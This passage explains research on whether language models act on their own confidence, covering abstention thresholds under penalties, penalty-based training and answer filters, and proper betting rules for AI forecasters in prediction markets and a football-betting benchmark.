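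In an appendix, Höltgen goes further and writes that risk aversion doesn't make much sense if we know we will be calibrated. This is true for an agent that cares only about its total over the set. If the port knew that exactly 10 of the next 100 days would be stormy, full operation would earn 500 and reduced operation 460, with no risk in either total. But a correct probability of 10% for each day doesn't guarantee exactly 10 storms. If the days are independent, the number of storms will usually be between 4 and 16, and the port must still decide how much weight to give to runs with many storms.

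Höltgen thinks calibration is too much to hope for on a small set of grave decisions, such as choices of treatment for breast cancer, and that caution may be more sensible there. He suggests representing this caution with ranges of probabilities. Such caution should fade as the port's record grows, whereas a port that weights each day by r(p) = p² would keep running a reduced service on 10% days.

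## Do language models act on their own probabilities?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can state how likely their answers are to be right, but they may not use these probabilities to make choices, whether by expected utility or any other rule. Researchers have tested whether they do mainly by letting models decline to answer exam questions, and more recently by letting them bet.

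### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If a model's confidence, its probability that its answer is right, is c, then answering has an expected score of

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ = c(1 + λ) − λ.

This is positive when c is above λ/(1 + λ), so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4, 91% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 100.

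For λ = 8, the model should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/9. The port switches from full to reduced operation at a storm probability of 1/9 too, because the ratio of gain to loss is the same.

### Models that answer whatever the penalty

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions with four options. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and told the model to score as high as possible.

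In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so refusing could never do worse than answering, however an agent weighs risk. Yet on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models refused only 6–42% of the time. They also made the opposite mistake, refusing some questions when a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing.

The same models did much better when Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a pure gamble on which of four boxes contained a prize. With nothing to gain, they refused 93–99% of the time. They could evidently compare payoffs when they didn't also have to solve a problem and judge their own answer, and the researchers think the models struggle to combine these skills. In one sample output, a model was 95% confident and stood to gain 1 point or lose 8. It decided that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although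 answering had an expected score of +0.55.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They raised the penalty for a wrong answer in steps up to 100 and asked for a numerical confidence with each answer. The questions came from GPQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

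The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, as it should, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties that called for frequent abstention. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found the same pattern in eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2. With penalties of up to 100, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

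### Ignored confidence and overconfidence

A model can lose points because it ignores its stated confidence or because that confidence is too high. Results from Wang and colleagues can be used to compare these two causes. They calculated how much each model would have gained by applying the threshold to its stated confidence, first assuming that this confidence was accurate and then using the actual answers. The table gives both figures for five models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties (λ) of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ, so the difference between a right and a wrong answer is always 1.

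| Model | Average stated confidence | Gain if stated confidence were accurate | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.37 | 0.68 |

GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence of 91% was close to the threshold, so taken at face value, it gave the model little reason to abstain. Its losses came mostly from overconfidence, since its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 84 percentage points. By contrast, over half of GPT-5-nano's loss was predictable from its stated confidence, but it still answered.

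Wang and colleagues emphasise that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. This description fits GPT-5-nano better than GPT-4.1-mini. The ten models were very poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, with expected calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. Even with the threshold applied for them, all ten scored below zero at the high penalties, so they would have done better by never answering. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of only 0.06, and applying the threshold raised its average score across all penalties from 0.37 to 0.39.

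A model's stated confidence may also differ from whatever internal estimate guides its behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and a study of internal signals suggests that it matters.

### Evidence that confidence does affect abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, after correcting these probabilities on separate questions. They then repeated the questions, adding a fifth option to abstain and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

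GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence, measured in the first round, predicted which ones far better than question difficulty or subject matter did. An extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Verbal confidence, which the model stated in a separate step, also helped predict abstention, although it was worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers.

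To test whether a model's confidence causes its choice to answer or abstain, Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma 3 27B, whose internal computations are open to researchers. They measured the difference between its internal activity on high- and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. The model normally abstained on 28% of questions. Adding the difference lowered the rate to 7%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. About two thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between the abstention option and the real answers.

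This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but the signal may not be pure confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the pattern probably also contains some tendency to abstain. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

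In a final test, the prompt told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma's behavior hardly changed until the threshold reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues reworded the prompt for it.

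These findings are compatible with models' failures in the penalty experiments, because those experiments required models to work out the threshold themselves, whereas Kumaran and colleagues gave them a general warning or a threshold stated as a percentage. Apparently, models can use confidence to decide whether to abstain and can compare payoffs in a simple gamble, but do not reliably do both in the same task.

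### Making the choice in a separate step

Because models seem to have difficulty combining skills, Wu and colleagues split the task into three calls. In the first, the model answers the question. In the second, it estimates the probability that the answer is right, and in the third, it decides whether to answer given that probability and the payoffs. The table shows the six models' average scores on GPQA as a share of the maximum possible.

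| Method | +1 if right, −8 if wrong | +8 if right, −1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of payoffs or refusal | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs and refusal in one prompt | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| The three steps in one prompt | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Three separate calls | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Separate calls helped a lot when mistakes were heavily penalized. GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05, and two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved. Listing the same steps in a single prompt didn't have this effect. Models explicitly calculated expected values much more often in separate calls. Their probabilities were also better calibrated when the second call included only the chosen answer, without the reasoning behind it.

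But the average score of −1.31 is still worse than the score for refusing every question. When the penalty for mistakes was small, separate calls lowered the score, because models kept refusing questions on which even a random guess had a positive expected score. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases.

An operator who knows the payoffs can also use code for the third step, as Wang and colleagues did when they applied the threshold outside the model. The arithmetic is then always right, and the remaining losses come from poor probabilities.

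### Training with penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues attribute models' reluctance to abstain to how developers train them. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess is never worse than admitting ignorance. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The usual reward is the case λ = 0, in which the threshold for answering is zero.

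A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained on hard problems from the MATH mathematics benchmark. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

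Each model does best under the penalty it trained with. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the number of wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. At a penalty of 10, the model gave up about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only because the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one.

A similar experiment used logic puzzles and an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. With a penalty of 1, the model learned to abstain on about 60% of hard puzzles but only 10% of easier ones, and its share of wrong answers fell from 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20, training went wrong and the model abstained on everything. It would therefore score 0 under that penalty, whereas the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56.

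The training mostly gives a model a fixed degree of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on varying penalties, stating the current penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. An agent that faces different stakes from day to day would therefore need several models.

Several models can also be used in sequence, with each question going first to the most cautious model and then to a less cautious one each time a model abstains. On the mathematics problems, this procedure got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 calls per question. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty got 91.1% right.

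### Filtering the answers

Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and decide afterwards which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tested this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. The user sets a confidence threshold τ. A right answer then earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns 0. This is the earlier scoring rule divided by 1 + λ, so the same threshold applies.

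The simplest filter prompts the original model to check whether its answer is true, converts the response into a calibrated probability using 500 separate questions, and shows the answer if that probability is above τ. The learned filter works the same way but uses a copy of the model that Terven and colleagues trained on 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers. The table gives averages for thresholds of 65% and 85% on two question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

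| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned filter showed more answers than the simple one and made fewer mistakes. At the 85% threshold, the simple filter showed only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the learned filter showed about 21%. On NQ-Open, neither filter did better than abstaining on every question. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated both filters on TriviaQA, and guarantees from held-out data don't carry over to a different kind of question.

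The grading was also imperfect, because it accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. A check of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that had been marked wrong. Correcting these labels hardly changed the learned filter's advantage on TriviaQA.

Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself by reinforcement learning, in four variants, but found no consistent improvement from the changes they compared. This kind of training samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One difficulty is that if every response in the group is an answer, raising τ lowers all the scores equally, and the model learns nothing about the threshold. The twelve training runs took about 24 hours, compared with less than 2 hours for the three runs of the learned filter.

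### How an accurate forecaster can lose money

An agent in a betting market must compare its probability with a price and decide how much to stake. Accuracy alone doesn't ensure a profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a public leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades. Every agent on it lost money, although several had better accuracy scores than the market.

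Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, where each contract pays 1 if its outcome occurs. A negative number in the table means the bettor sells contracts.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Contracts under the Kelly rule | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Contracts under the alternative rule | −0.32 | 0.44 | −0.12 |

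Both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly closer to the truth under the quadratic (Brier) score. The squared distances from the true probabilities are 0.918 and 0.980. With fair odds, a Kelly bettor divides their whole wealth in proportion to the forecast and so buys 0.64/0.80 = 0.8 contracts on A, and likewise for B and C. The expected payout per unit of wealth is

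0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72,

an average loss of 28%.

Gu and colleagues explain that the Kelly rule treats the forecast as the truth. The choice of score also matters. The Kelly rule corresponds to the logarithmic score, and this forecaster does worse than the market on that score because 4% is a very bad forecast for an event with a probability of 80%. A forecaster who beats the market on the logarithmic score makes money on average with the Kelly rule. The example therefore shows the risk of judging accuracy with one score and setting stakes with another.

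### Proper betting

The alternative rule, which Gu and colleagues call proper betting, matches the stakes to the score. Write p for the forecast, q for the market prices and G(p) for the expected score of someone who announces p when p is true. The number of contracts on each outcome is the corresponding entry of

∇G(p) − ∇G(q),

where ∇G lists how fast G changes with each probability. For the quadratic score this is 2(p − q), so the bettor buys or sells in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. For the logarithmic score it is ln p − ln q.

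Gu and colleagues prove that the expected profit is

score advantage over the market + divergence between forecast and price − cost of moving the price.

For the quadratic score, the divergence is the squared distance between forecast and price. In the example, the score advantage is 0.062 and the divergence is 0.078, so the expected profit is their sum, 0.14, if the bets are too small to move the price. Because the divergence is never negative, a forecaster who beats the market on the chosen score has a positive expected profit, provided the divergence covers the cost of moving the price. Gu and colleagues also prove that any other rule with this guarantee must be the same apart from changes such as scaling all the stakes up or down.

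The formula also shows why a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can make money. Suppose an event has a price of 0.5, a true probability of 60% and a forecast of 90%. The score advantage is −0.16 but the divergence is 0.32, so proper betting has an expected profit of 0.16. The expected profit is positive because the forecast and the true probability are both above the price. The stake in proper betting doesn't depend on the bettor's wealth, whereas a Kelly bettor with the same forecast would stake 80% of their wealth each time and soon lose nearly all of it.

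Proper betting guarantees only a positive expected profit. It doesn't maximise profit or growth, or limit losses along the way. A bettor also needs evidence that they beat the market on a particular score, because a score advantage on one event can't be observed. For a series of bets, the same formula holds with the average scores actually achieved.

Gu and colleagues tested several rules on thousands of forecasts by AI models and report that only proper betting reliably turned accuracy into profit. The models differed in how they forecast, and the best score for setting the stakes varied with those differences. The researchers also ran an AI agent with real money for a month on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and describe its returns as encouraging but preliminary. A month is a very short trial for a betting strategy. Nicole Kagan, a co-author, works at Kalshi Research, and the researchers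 warn readers not to take the results as trading advice.

### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the whole task, from forecasting to betting. The agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time. They had past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and could write and run their own prediction programs. Their goal was to maximise the long-run growth of their bankroll, and the reward for each matchday was the change in the bankroll's logarithm.

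Every model lost money on average over five runs. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 8%, and only 3 of the 25 runs ended with a profit. Several models went broke in some runs. Experts with experience at betting funds helped write a 52-point scheme for grading the strategies, and the highest score, for Claude Opus 4.6, was 26.5%. Neither giving that model research papers on sports betting nor running it in different software improved its results.

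These losses don't show whether the models forecast badly or staked badly. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so a bettor without an edge would lose roughly 5% of each stake on average, and professional odds are hard to beat. But Grady and colleagues found that the models allowed too little for errors in their own estimates, the problem that fractional Kelly staking addresses.

The agents could also bet almost nothing. They had to place at least one bet per matchday, but it could be a penny. Over the season's 120 matchdays, an agent that found no edge could have limited its loss to £1.20, or about 0.5% of its £220 starting bankroll.
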